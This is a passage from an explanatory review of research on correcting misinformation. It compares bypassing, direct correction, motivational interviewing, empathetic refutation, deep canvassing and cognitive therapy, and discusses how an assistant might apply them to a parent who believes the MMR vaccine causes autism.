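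Participants then rated how likely they were to support restrictions on producing GM food, from 1 to 5, and how strongly they believed the false claim.

| | Bypassing | Correction | False article only | No false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for restrictions, Experiment 1 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.63 | – |
| Support for restrictions, Experiment 2 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.98 | – |
| Support for restrictions, Experiment 3 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.08 |
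| Belief in the false claim, Experiment 1 (1 to 5) | 2.18 | 1.61 | 2.27 | – |
| Belief in the false claim, Experiment 2 (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 1.84 | 2.96 | – |
| Belief in the false claim, Experiment 3 (share who agreed) | 81% | 56% | 76% | 59% |

Both methods reduced support for restrictions in every experiment, and attitudes towards the restrictions changed in the same way. Only correction reliably reduced belief in the false claim. In Experiment 3, the corrected group was about as likely to believe the tumour claim as people who had never read it. The bypassing group was as likely to believe it as people who had received no reply.

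People who read the hunger article in Experiment 1 were no more convinced than the other groups that GM food can relieve hunger, so the article probably reminded them of something they already believed. The claim in Experiment 2, that GM crops help bees, was new to most participants. Belief in it averaged 3.42 out of 5 among those who had read the article about bees and 2.01 in the control group.

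The bee article also lowered belief in the allergy claim in Experiment 2, from 2.96 to 2.47, a little under half the drop produced by the correction. Lee and Albarracín note that attitudes can influence beliefs, though usually weakly, so people who had just begun to think better of GM crops may have found the allergy claim less plausible. But the bee article had no such effect on the tumour claim in Experiment 3. The difference might be due to the new claim, the new sample or the question format. Participants in Experiment 3 could only agree or disagree, and someone whose confidence drops from 90 to 60 percent still agrees.

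At the end of each experiment, the researchers gave everyone, including the bypassing groups, accurate information that directly refuted the false article. A user whose assistant only bypasses the claim gets no such correction.

### Is bypassing as effective as correction?

Calabrese and Albarracín conclude that bypassing is "just as effective" as correction at reducing opposition to GM food. They base this on finding no significant difference between the two groups, but an experiment with too few participants can also produce that result when a real difference exists.

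In Experiment 1 there were about 120 people in each group, and the standard deviations for support were 1.29 after bypassing and 1.19 after correction. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is therefore

√(1.29²/120 + 1.19²/120) ≈ 0.16

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × 0.16 = 0.31 points on either side of the observed difference. That difference was 0.07 points in favour of bypassing, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.38 in favour of bypassing to 0.24 in favour of correction. Compared with the control group, bypassing had lowered support by 0.44 points and correction by 0.37. The uncertainty about which was better was thus almost as large as the effects themselves.

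The same calculation gives margins of about 0.37 points for Experiment 2 and 0.24 for Experiment 3. Pooling all three experiments, with more weight on the more precise results, puts bypassing ahead by 0.04 points, give or take 0.17. This makes it unlikely that one method is far better than the other. But bypassing lowered support by about 0.4 points overall, and the experiments could have missed a difference half that large.

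The conclusion that both methods "eliminated" the false article's impact in Experiment 3 has a similar problem. Support for restrictions in the bypassing and correction groups did not differ significantly from support among people who had not read the article. But the article raised average support by 0.50 points, and bypassing removed 0.31 points of that increase and correction 0.29, or about 60 percent each.

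### Whether people have already made up their minds

*Bypassing versus correcting misinformation* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2024) reported six preregistered experiments in which bypassing generally changed attitudes and intentions more than correction did. Its advantage depended on what people were doing when they first encountered the false claim.

A person who reads in a headline that GM foods carry health risks may focus on whether the claim is true, and may come to believe it without yet deciding whether GM foods are bad. Another person may focus on whether GM foods are good or bad, and so form an attitude immediately. Bypassing worked better than correction among people who had been forming beliefs, but no better among those who had formed attitudes. How deeply people processed the information did not explain the difference.

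Granados Samayoa and Albarracín think the likely reason is anchoring, the tendency of a first judgment to hold later ones close to it. Someone who has only formed a belief must still work out an attitude when asked for one, and takes a newly learned benefit into account. Someone who has already decided that GM foods are bad starts from that judgment and adjusts it. Correction did worse in the belief-forming case because the false claim kept influencing people's attitudes after they had read that it was untrue, another instance of the continued influence effect.

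However, the corrections in these experiments were simple negations, the weakest way to correct somebody, and the misinformation consisted of false news headlines, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Is ‘Bypassing’ a Better Way to Battle Misinformation?*. Bypassing had no clear advantage in the 2023 experiments, which used a full refutation with an alternative explanation. Together, the two papers most naturally suggest that bypassing changes attitudes more than a bare "that's false" but about as much as a good refutation. An assistant can write a good refutation as easily as a bare denial, so this advantage matters less to an assistant than to someone writing a short label on a social media post. Albarracín also cautioned against concluding that bypassing is better in all circumstances.

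For entrenched beliefs, the result about attitudes matters more. The user with the letter decided long ago that the vaccine is bad, so they resemble the participants for whom bypassing had no advantage. Lee and Albarracín add that once people have an attitude, any belief about the subject can bring it back to mind. A sentence about how well the vaccine prevents measles might remind this user how much they dislike the vaccine.

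Calabrese and Albarracín expected almost the opposite. They suggested that bypassing might work better than correction when a correction threatens someone's identity, or when someone strongly dislikes GM food and resents being challenged. Both could be right, since a settled attitude might weaken the effect of any new information, while a threat to identity weakens corrections in particular. But the experiments can't show how these influences combine in someone who has believed a claim for years, because participants had usually met the false claim only minutes before the reply. They may well have already had opinions about GM food, but they had not based anything on this particular story about corn. *Beyond Correction*, a conference abstract by Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2023), reports that bypassing also matched correction for conspiracy theories, but that work too concerned the effects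 of exposure to the theories rather than long commitment to one.

### Beliefs that people brought with them

*Controversies and challenges of vaccination*, an interview with the epidemiologist Elizabeth Miller, describes a trial by Nyhan and colleagues that resembles the user's situation. The researchers randomly assigned American parents to a control group or to one of four messages. One message corrected the false claim with official information about the lack of evidence that MMR causes autism. The other three were about the diseases the vaccine prevents: a description of their dangers, pictures of sick children, and the story of an infant who almost died of measles. None of the four made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate.

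Among parents with the most negative views, some messages appeared to increase misperceptions or reduce willingness to vaccinate. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that the pictures of sick children increased belief that vaccines cause autism. The effect is surprising for a message about something else, and like other reports of backfire, it needs replication before anyone relies on it. One possible explanation is that frightening pictures make every kind of harm to a child easier to imagine, including the harm parents already blamed on the vaccine.

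The trial suggests caution about the redirecting reply that warns the user of pneumonia and swelling of the brain. The successful bypassing articles described benefits, such as less hunger and more bees, while the messages in this trial described threats. An assistant could instead tell the user that two doses would almost certainly protect the daughter from measles, and leave out the worst complications unless the user asks. It is still unclear whether this would work better with such parents.

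The more recent *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure* (Jamieson, Gibson and Jamieson, 2025) examines a false claim already in wide circulation. Joseph Ladapo, Florida's surgeon general, had called for a halt to messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against COVID-19 because, he said, DNA fragments in them might become part of a recipient's own DNA. In July 2024, 15 percent of a national US sample believed that COVID-19 vaccines change people's DNA, up seven percentage points from April 2021.

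The researchers wrote two explanations that never mentioned this claim. One, which they classify as bypassing, described how mRNA vaccines work. In the other, which they call foreclosing, they described how human cells destroy foreign DNA and pointed out that a stray fragment "doesn't have the tools to insert itself into our DNA". Foreclosing closely resembles Lepoutre's positive counterspeech, because anyone who accepts the explanation would find it hard to believe the false claim as well.

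Their first study, with 1,540 people in the analysis, used both explanations in words and pictures. The second, with 2,038, used a 105-second animation about how cells protect themselves, and one group also received the material from the first study. The researchers scored participants' answers to questions about mRNA vaccines from 0 (unfounded) to 1 (fits the evidence).

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
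| Unrelated material | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Ladapo's claims only | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Ladapo's claims, then the explanation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The explanation, then Ladapo's claims | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The explanations undid most or all of the damage, whether people saw them before or after the claims. The effects were small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers note that they were only slightly smaller than the gap between people with and without a college degree.

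Unlike in most of the GM food results, belief in the specific false claim also fell. In five of six comparisons, people who had seen an explanation as well as Ladapo's claims were less likely to think that the vaccines change DNA. The foreclosing explanation about cells probably caused the drop, since it appeared in both studies and worked without the bypassing explanation in the second. No group saw only the bypassing explanation, and no group read a direct correction, so we can't tell from these trials how either compares with the foreclosing explanation.

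For the user with the letter, though, they suggest that explaining how autism develops before birth could weaken the theory about the nephew, while information about measles would leave it intact.

### Delayed effects and independent tests

The GM food experiments measured their outcomes after only a short delay, but Jamieson and colleagues questioned many of their first study's participants again months later. They compared those who had seen only the explanations with those who had seen unrelated material. After two months, the advantage on the main scale had shrunk from 0.061 to 0.018, or to about a third. On whether the vaccines change DNA, the advantage fell from 0.057 to 0.039 after two months and had disappeared after eleven. On a question about children's health, about half of the advantage still remained at eleven months.

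The gains from the long refutation course about American elections also fell to about a third of their original size within two weeks. Nobody can say whether bypassing or correction has the longer-lasting effect without an experiment that follows a group given each over the same period. The expectancy-value sum gives some reason to expect bypassing to fade faster if it works by bringing a benefit to mind, since the user will not always think of the benefit when the subject comes up.

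Albarracín or Calabrese co-wrote each of these direct comparisons between bypassing and correction. Jamieson and colleagues are a different team, but they work at the same centre as Albarracín, who commented on a draft of their paper. The idea has an older, independent precursor. *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies* (Tybout, Calder and Sternthal, 1981) found that directly refuting a damaging rumour did not work, while two strategies derived from theories of how people process information did. That result supports the general idea, but it concerned a rumour in marketing and is not a replication of the later experiments.

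An assistant can combine correction and bypassing. In the worked example, correcting the harm and adding the benefit raised the attitude to +0.6, higher than either did alone when the person had both beliefs in mind. Calabrese, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies*, tested this combination in AI chatbots responding to misinformation about contraceptives. The chatbot that did both made people more willing to recommend contraception than the control conditions did, and reduced belief in the misinformation. Participants found it warmer and more competent than the chatbot that only corrected, and it provoked less reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressuring them. This suggests that an assistant can keep the friendliness of bypassing without leaving the false belief in place.

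### When a changed belief changes behaviour

Even a successful correction may do little to change what people do. Lee and Albarracín report that the average correlation between a belief and the related behaviour is 0.17. At that correlation, the belief accounts for about 3 percent (0.17 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

This average combines kinds of belief that differ in how strongly they correlate with behaviour. Beliefs about outcomes, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", have an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.12 for beliefs about whether something exists, which include many conspiracy theories. Lee and Albarracín attribute the gap to the length of the reasoning between the belief and the action. The user's belief that MMR causes autism is about an outcome, but even a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to only 9 percent of the variation in behaviour.

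Another condition in Lee and Albarracín's belief-to-behaviour model is that the person has a decision in view. As indirect evidence, they cite prompts that ask social media users to think about accuracy, which help people tell true posts from false ones but hardly affect which false posts they share. Corrections may also change behaviour more when they suggest a specific action. They cite a study from a health crisis in which messages that listed preventive actions raised both people's intentions to act and their sense of how serious the threat was.

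The model is hard to reconcile with the expectancy-value sum. Lee and Albarracín object that earlier theories add up a person's beliefs without accounting for whether, when or how a particular belief affects what the person does. On their account, different beliefs can lead the same person to contradictory actions at different times. The user might agree to the injection after a conversation about measles and cancel the appointment after a call from the nephew's mother. Including only the beliefs a person has in mind at the time makes the two theories more compatible, but it also means that an attitude measured just after someone reads an article poorly predicts what they will do a month later.

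Because attitudes and habits can outlast the beliefs that produced them, Lee and Albarracín recommend correcting beliefs early, and turning to attitudes, social norms and habits once these guide behavior instead. Bypassing works on attitudes, but based on the six experiments, they think its advantage over correction may be greatest when people have not yet formed an attitude or do not have it in mind. They also suggest bypassing might work better than correction for beliefs about what exists, because it offers a new and shorter route to a decision, but the experiments so far have mostly used beliefs about outcomes.

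In *From beliefs to behavior* (2025), Lee and Albarracín reply to two commentaries on the model. Tormala and Rucker stressed that attitudes are closer to behaviour than beliefs are, and that an attitude's strength matters. Critcher and Galak distinguished decisions people make unprompted from those triggered by an opportunity or a direct prompt. The experiments show that bypassing changes attitudes, but a newly changed attitude may be too weak to last until the next prompt, such as a reminder from the clinic.

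Participants in the GM food experiments did not have to buy or refuse anything, and Calabrese and Albarracín say that effects on behaviour remain to be tested. The closest evidence, from Jamieson and colleagues, is discouraging. Participants' knowledge improved, but none of the planned comparisons showed an effect on how likely they said they were to take a new mRNA vaccine.

In Lee and Albarracín's review, the most effective ways of changing behaviour work without changing beliefs. Making an action easier has large effects on average, and social support and habits have medium ones. An assistant could find a nearby vaccination appointment or suggest that the user bring a relative who vaccinated their own children. An appointment will not help while the user is determined to refuse, but it could help a user who has begun to reconsider, whether because of a correction or a thought about measles.

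## What motivational interviewing does with disagreement

An assistant that bypasses a false belief has to choose a fact that might outweigh it, whereas in motivational interviewing the person who might change supplies the reasons. The American psychologist William Miller first described the method in 1983 as a treatment for problem drinking, when many addiction counsellors confronted their clients.

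Miller came to motivational interviewing through an unexpected result in a trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinkers. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) recounts how three supervisors ranked the trial's nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The rankings accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later (*r* = 0.82), and a quarter of it after two years. The kind of behaviour therapy clients received mattered far less. Nine counsellors are too few to establish the size of such an effect, but the result turned Miller's attention to how counsellors talk to clients.

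### How a session might go

Motivational interviewers rely on open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists another core skill, informing or advising only with the client's permission.

Suppose the user with the letter took it to a counsellor trained in the method. The counsellor might open with "What worries you most about this vaccine?", which invites a story instead of a yes or no. After hearing about the nephew, the counsellor reflects what the user seems to mean: "You watched him lose his words, and you're frightened of seeing that happen to your daughter." Reflecting "The vaccine took his words away" would endorse the false claim. An affirmation, such as "You're putting a lot of thought into keeping her safe", recognises something good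 in what the person is doing.

If the user then mentions a measles outbreak at a nearby school, the counsellor asks more about it, because the user has raised a reason to vaccinate without prompting. Later, the counsellor summarises both worries together, saying that the user dreads a repeat of what happened to the nephew and also loses sleep over the outbreak. So far, the counsellor hasn't said whether the vaccine causes autism.

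The counsellor shares facts through the ask-offer-ask technique that Lee and Albarracín describe, also called elicit-provide-elicit. After asking what the user has heard about MMR and autism, the counsellor asks permission to share what researchers have found. If the user agrees, the counsellor might mention the WHO review and the age at which signs of autism often appear. The counsellor then asks "What do you make of that?" and listens to the answer instead of defending the review. The decision remains the user's, and the counsellor accepts it even if it is still no.

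### Why arguing might strengthen the other side

Change talk is anything a client says in favour of the change under discussion, such as "I'd hate her to catch measles." Sustain talk is anything in favour of leaving things as they are, such as "She's healthy, so why risk it?" Miller's theory is that people are more likely to change if they voice more change talk and less sustain talk. An ambivalent person has reasons on both sides, so when a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to defend the status quo.

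Miller connected this with two older psychological theories. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their words and attitudes conflict, and may change their attitudes to match their words. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from what they say and do. On either theory, hearing yourself argue for something makes you favour it more.

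If an assistant told the user that the MMR vaccine is safe, the user might answer with the date of the injection, the boy's silence and a friend's similar story. The user would then have rehearsed the case against the vaccine and thought of nothing in its favour. This prediction is about what people go on to do, so it could be true even though corrections rarely increase belief in a false claim. But it requires both that arguing produces sustain talk and that sustain talk makes change less likely.

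### How counsellors affect what clients say

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan's *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993) is the best-known test. The researchers randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups immediately received a two-session check-up with personal feedback on their drinking, while the third waited. In one check-up group, the counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and confronted any resistance. In the other, the same counsellors listened reflectively and asked about the clients' own concerns. These clients voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as the clients who were confronted.

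Because the assignment was random, the counsellors' style probably caused the difference in what clients said. Clients' drinking fell by 57 percent within six weeks and was still down a year later, with no overall difference between the two styles. However, with only about 14 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small or moderate difference.

The trial also found that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client tended to be drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Confrontation may not have caused the drinking, because counsellors using the confrontational style were meant to confront resistance. The clients most determined to keep drinking would therefore have been confronted most, and they might have drunk just as much whatever the counsellor said.

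Studies of what happens within a session avoid part of this problem. Miller and Rose cite work by Patterson and Forgatch in which clients' resistance rose and fell in steps as therapists switched between directive and reflective styles. Differences between stubborn and willing clients can't explain that pattern, because the same clients became more resistant and then less. Moyers and colleagues coded 38 sessions from a large alcohol trial, one utterance at a time. Change talk tended to follow replies that fitted the method, and sustain talk tended to follow replies that didn't. Clients also influenced counsellors. After a client voiced change talk, the counsellor's next reply was more likely to fit the method, presumably because it is easier to be patient with a client who is moving towards change.

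### Whether change talk leads to change

The second link has weaker support. In the 1993 trial, clients who resisted more drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months, but the amount of change talk didn't predict their drinking. A later trial with drug users initially had the same result. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein then re-examined the recordings, separating statements of desire, ability, reasons and need from statements of commitment, and rating how strong each one was. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted drug use, and whether it grew over the session mattered most.

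Other researchers have only partly confirmed this. Commitment also predicted how much problem gamblers gambled over the following year. But in 1,055 brief conversations about alcohol at an emergency department, clients' statements about their ability to change predicted their later drinking, while their statements of commitment did not.

Amrhein's recordings also suggest what can happen when a counsellor presses on despite a client's resistance. The therapists were following a manual that told them to present test results and agree a plan for change in one session. Clients who later did badly became less committed when they heard the results and again when the therapist asked for a plan. Miller, who wrote the manual, thinks the therapists lost these clients by ignoring their resistance. But people who weren't going to change anyway may have balked when asked to promise it.

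These links between talk and outcome are all correlations. Miller and Rose themselves doubt that voicing change talk causes change, since chanting "I will change" a hundred times would hardly work. They think it more likely that a client privately reaches a decision, which then shows up in both speech and behaviour. If they are right, an assistant may coax a user into saying "I'd hate her to catch measles" without changing the user's mind.

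There is some evidence that motivational interviewing works better than sympathetic listening alone. In a randomised trial with moderately severe problem drinkers, Sellman and colleagues found that a therapy combining motivational interviewing with feedback reduced heavy drinking more than either non-directive counselling or a single session of feedback.

### Trials with parents and patients

In Quebec, Gagneur's team offered mothers a 20-minute session in their hospital rooms a day or two after they gave birth. A research assistant talked about the diseases that early vaccines prevent, about side effects and about the mother's fears, and adapted the session to whether she already intended to vaccinate. The researchers then looked up the babies' vaccinations in a regional registry and compared them with those of babies whose mothers nobody had approached.

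In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned mothers at two hospitals in south-eastern France to receive either a motivational interview of 10 to 30 minutes or a four-page leaflet from a midwife.

Two American trials randomised whole institutions. In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) studied children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines. Clinicians in the intervention group learned to start by announcing that the child was due for vaccines, and to switch to motivational interviewing if the parent objected. In *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) trained 1,575 staff at five veterans' health facilities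 and compared COVID-19 vaccination there with vaccination at five others.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagneur and colleagues | Session or no session, not randomised; 2,389 infants | Vaccination | 75.9% against 68.6% fully vaccinated at seven months |
| Verger and colleagues | Interview or leaflet, randomised; 733 mothers | Hesitancy and intention | Hesitancy fell 5.8 points more (out of 100); intention rose 0.6 points more (on a scale from 1 to 10) |
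| Opel and colleagues | Trained or untrained clinicians at 24 randomised clinics; 937 children | Vaccination | 22.2% against 18.2% fully vaccinated on time; not significant |
| Seal and colleagues | Trained or untrained staff at 10 randomised facilities; 338,718 veterans | Vaccination | 38.9% against 34.4% had a dose; not significant after adjustment |

None of these trials measured whether anybody stopped believing a particular false claim. The French hesitancy score combined 13 answers about childhood vaccines, so it could fall even if a mother still believed a specific false claim. The Quebec study covered vaccines given to babies against diseases such as whooping cough and polio, but not MMR. *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* criticises that study for having no validated measure of anti-vaccination attitudes.

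The 7.3-point difference in the Quebec study is also less secure than it looks. In the comparison group, 13.8 percent of babies had been in the neonatal ward, compared with 4.5 percent in the other group, and more had older siblings. Gagneur and colleagues thought the siblings might have hidden part of the benefit, since mothers with other children had earlier been keener to vaccinate. But in their own analysis, babies with siblings were less likely to be fully vaccinated, so the imbalance probably exaggerated the benefit. After adjustment, vaccination was 8 percent more likely, or about 5.5 points on a base of 68.6 percent.

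The French trial has a better design, and its effect on hesitancy is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Among the most hesitant mothers, scores fell by 9.9 points more with the interview than with the leaflet, which is encouraging for anyone dealing with firm views. The rise in intention is harder to interpret, because the interview group began lower than the leaflet group (8.3 against 8.7) and finished slightly higher (9.0 against 8.8). Most mothers answered both questionnaires on the same day. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of a midwife's attention for up to half an hour. Verger and colleagues did not measure vaccination, since French law already required nearly all of these vaccines.

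The American trials may have failed because their clinicians didn't learn the method well enough. At the veterans' facilities, training lasted between 10 minutes and two hours, and few staff came to the optional follow-up sessions. Miller and Rose report that a workshop convinced counsellors they had mastered the method but didn't change what their clients said, while individual feedback and coaching did change it. The French midwives trained for several days and received feedback on a recorded interview.

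However, training may not be the whole explanation. Opel's clinicians had initial and refresher training, yet children at their clinics were more likely to be fully vaccinated on time in Washington State but not in Colorado. The researchers had not planned to compare the states, so this difference could be chance. Opening with "Sara is due for 2 shots today" also differs from opening with a question, and combining that opening with motivational interviewing may work less well than either approach alone. And two of the American results concern vaccination itself, which is harder to change than an answer on a questionnaire.

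Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy*, pooled the available trials and found that people who received motivational interviewing or a related style were 7 percent more likely to get vaccinated than people who received usual care. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 22 percent less likely to 45 percent more likely, because only four randomised trials were available. Educational programmes, tested in 55 trials, raised the likelihood by 10 percent. These results give little basis for preferring one to the other, particularly since few of the studies checked whether practitioners were actually using the method.

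### Affirming the concern and refuting the claim

Some psychologists think motivational interviewing leaves false claims too much alone. According to *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, health workers have asked for training in how to address vaccine misinformation, which the method doesn't provide. Holford, Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore developed the empathetic refutational interview, which they introduced in *The empathetic refutational interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (2024). It has four steps:

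1. Ask open questions to find out what worries the person and why.
2. Affirm the concern without endorsing the false claim.
3. Explain why the claim is wrong and offer another explanation.
4. Give accurate information about vaccination.

The researchers call the "why" in the first step an attitude root, meaning the fear, ideology, distrust or sense of identity that makes a claim attractive. Suppose the user with the letter says that drug companies are hiding the link with autism. A general refutation would cite the 31 studies, which the user could dismiss as paid for by the companies. A tailored one might begin, "Companies have hidden side effects before, and it makes sense to ask who stands behind a study. The 1998 paper that started the autism claim turned out to be fraudulent, so it deserves the same suspicion." The assistant would then explain why the boy's symptoms appeared when they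 did. This reply contradicts the claim without disputing the user's distrust, which it applies to the 1998 paper.

Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the developers, told Medical Xpress (2024) that affirming deeply held attitudes makes people comfortable enough to take in a correction. Four online experiments with 2,545 participants, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided, tested the steps in simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. Hesitant participants found the doctor more compelling and trustworthy when the doctor refuted with empathy than when the doctor gave a general refutation or a tailored one without empathy. These opinions of a scripted doctor suggest that people would keep talking to such a doctor, but not that they would drop the false belief.

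*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Romanian general practice. Ten doctors trained in each method and ten untrained doctors talked to 334 hesitant patients, mostly about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The doctors chose their group based on which training day suited them, and the patients of those trained in empathetic refutation began with the most negative attitudes. The researchers therefore adjusted for patients' initial attitudes and which doctor they saw.

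| Adjusted difference from untrained doctors | Empathetic refutation | Motivational interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (standard deviations) | +0.38 | +0.36 |
| Willingness to be vaccinated (standard deviations) | +0.50 (significant) | +0.38 |
| Booked an appointment (percentage points) | +28 | +34 (significant) |

Fasce and colleagues describe empathetic refutation as slightly better for attitudes and willingness, and motivational interviewing as better for behaviour. The figures don't support either conclusion. One method reached statistical significance on willingness and the other on appointments, but the differences between the methods are much smaller than the uncertainty about either. It is safer to conclude that openly refuting a misconception did no visible harm, since patients were about as satisfied with the doctors who refuted as with those who did not.

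Half of the untrained doctors' patients also booked an appointment, even though they had been reluctant. Some of these doctors said they had never before had time to discuss vaccines at such length. Unhurried attention may have accounted for much of the benefit in every group, and an AI assistant doesn't have to rush because other patients are waiting. As in the other vaccine trials, nobody measured belief in specific claims. Fasce and colleagues mention earlier work in which refutation without empathy had promising effects on belief, although patients liked the conversation less. Empathy may therefore improve the relationship more than it helps correct false beliefs.

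### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is a related method from political campaigning. Canvassers go door to door, ask voters about a contested issue, listen without judging, and exchange personal stories about it. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), an experiment with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida. Conversations of about ten minutes about transgender people reduced prejudice compared with conversations on an unrelated subject, and the effect lasted at least three months.

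Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) suggests that exchanging stories without judgement is the part of the conversation that matters. In one experiment, voters' attitudes did not change when canvassers only gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers gave the same arguments but also exchanged stories without judgement, attitudes improved for at least four months. The effect was small (*d* = 0.08), or 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

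This is better causal evidence for non-judgmental conversation than the correlations from counselling, because the researchers randomly varied it. But they measured how people felt about a group and which policies they supported. A voter can warm to immigrants without changing their estimate of how many commit crimes. An assistant also has no personal stories to tell, and inventing a vaccinated daughter to win the user's trust would be a lie. It can ask for the user's stories or pass on real ones from other people, but this may not work as well as two people sharing their own stories in person.

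### Certainty about the claim and doubt about the decision

Motivational interviewing was designed for people who have mixed feelings about what to do. *Communicating with parents about vaccination* recommends its guiding style for parents who are ambivalent about vaccinating or resist the idea, and the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* recommends it for clients who are reluctant, ambivalent or defensive about change. A person who is certain that the vaccine caused a boy's autism may have no doubts about the cause to explore. But the same person may still have doubts about refusing the vaccine, because someone who is sure of one danger can also fear measles. An assistant using the method with this user would do better to ask about the decision whether to vaccinate than to search for doubts about the cause.

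It is unclear how well the method works on people who start out with firm views. Some of Amrhein's most successful clients began their session strongly committed to using drugs and ended it strongly committed to giving them up, but they had at least entered treatment. The most hesitant French mothers changed the most, whereas Opel's trial, which studied only parents with negative attitudes, found no overall benefit. One of the untrained Romanian doctors saw no point in trying it with conspiracy believers and preferred to focus on the undecided.

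Reasons for acting also differ from evidence that something is true. A drinker is the best authority on why they would like to drink less, so a counsellor can reasonably expect to hear the case for change from them. The user with the letter is not an authority on the causes of autism, and reflective listening cannot draw out 31 studies they have never read. Somebody has to supply that information to change the belief, and the rest of the method can at most make the user more willing to hear it.

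Researchers disagree about whether correcting misconceptions is part of motivational interviewing. Lee and Albarracín say the method allows it, while Fasce and colleagues say the method does not include refutation, even though practitioners offer information with permission. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds. A counsellor who says, with the user's permission, that 31 studies found no causal link has contradicted the claim, whatever the counsellor calls it. A counsellor who offers only facts about measles, or who respects the user's wish not to hear about autism, is redirecting the conversation.

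A practitioner who avoids contradicting a false claim can also slip into agreeing with it. One Romanian doctor trained in motivational interviewing told the researchers, "I will not contradict them. I always say: 'Yes, it's true'", and described then presenting another side. Motivational interviewing doesn't require this accommodation. The doctor could have said "I can see why it looked that way" and then asked permission to explain what else might account for it.

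## How cognitive therapy weakens fixed beliefs

Motivational interviewing draws out a person's reasons for acting and mostly leaves aside whether a belief is true. Cognitive therapists examine that question with the patient, usually without announcing that the belief is false. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed the treatment, which later merged with behaviour therapy to become cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *How effective psychological treatments work* (Salkovskis, Sighvatsson and Sigurdsson, 2024) recounts that Beck trained as a psychoanalyst and set out to confirm Freud's idea that depressed people turn a hidden rage against themselves. He found that their dreams were less hostile than other people's and focused on rejection and loss, so he dropped the idea and began to study how patients saw themselves.

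### Examining a belief step by step

In guided discovery, the therapist uses questions and tests to help patients examine their own beliefs. *Googling and health anxiety in older age*, a case study of a patient called Evie, describes some of the tools. Evie kept a weekly record of anxious thoughts, and the therapist asked Socratic questions, which lead a person to work out an answer instead of being told it. The therapist also used "downward arrowing", which involves repeatedly asking what it would mean if a thought were true, until the patient reaches the belief underneath.

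Suppose a patient called Ruth has frequent headaches and is sure she has a brain tumour, although her doctors have examined her and found nothing wrong. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Step | What Ruth does | Belief in the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| State the belief and its strength | Writes "I have a brain tumour that the doctors missed" | 90% |
| List the evidence | For: headaches and tiredness. Against: a normal scan, and three years of headaches that have not got worse | 85% |
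| Generate other explanations | Suggests poor sleep, tension and the hours she spends reading about tumours | 70% |
| Test a prediction | Stops looking up symptoms on alternate days for two weeks and finds that her headaches are milder on those days | – |
| Rate the belief again | Compares the result with what she had predicted | 40% |

The wording in the first step matters because Ruth couldn't test "something is wrong with me". The test is useful because the two explanations predict different results. A tumour would hurt just as much whether or not she read about tumours, but headaches caused by worry should ease when she reads less.

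Guided discovery is very different from bypassing, even though the therapist never contradicts Ruth. A bypassing therapist might have talked about everything she could enjoy if she spent less time at the doctor's. Here her attention stays on the tumour and the evidence for it, so the process resembles a refutation in which the patient supplies the arguments. The therapist still has a lot of influence, because they choose the questions and help design the test.

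### Theory A and Theory B

Ruth may find it easier to compare the tumour explanation with one detailed alternative than with a list of possibilities. In the "Theory A / Theory B" technique, Theory A is the feared explanation and Theory B is a less threatening account of the same experiences. Psychology Tools' *Theory A Theory B* describes the technique as reframing a problem as the result of a belief or worry instead of a fact.

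Ruth's Theory A is "I have a brain tumour." Her Theory B might be "I am so worried about tumours that I notice every twinge and keep checking for more, which makes the headaches worse." The therapist asks what evidence supports each theory, what each predicts, and what Ruth should do if each is true. Under Theory A, she should have more scans, which she has tried without lasting relief, and under Theory B, she should check less. She can try Theory B for two weeks without first giving up Theory A.

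The technique also suits obsessive-compulsive disorder. Salkovskis (1999) argues in *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder* that the key to the disorder is how people interpret unwanted thoughts, typically as a sign that they could be responsible for harm. A new father who keeps picturing himself dropping the baby may conclude that he is dangerous (Theory A). Theory B would be that he is a careful parent frightened by an unwanted thought. Both theories explain the picture in his mind equally well, but Theory B also explains why it upsets him so much.

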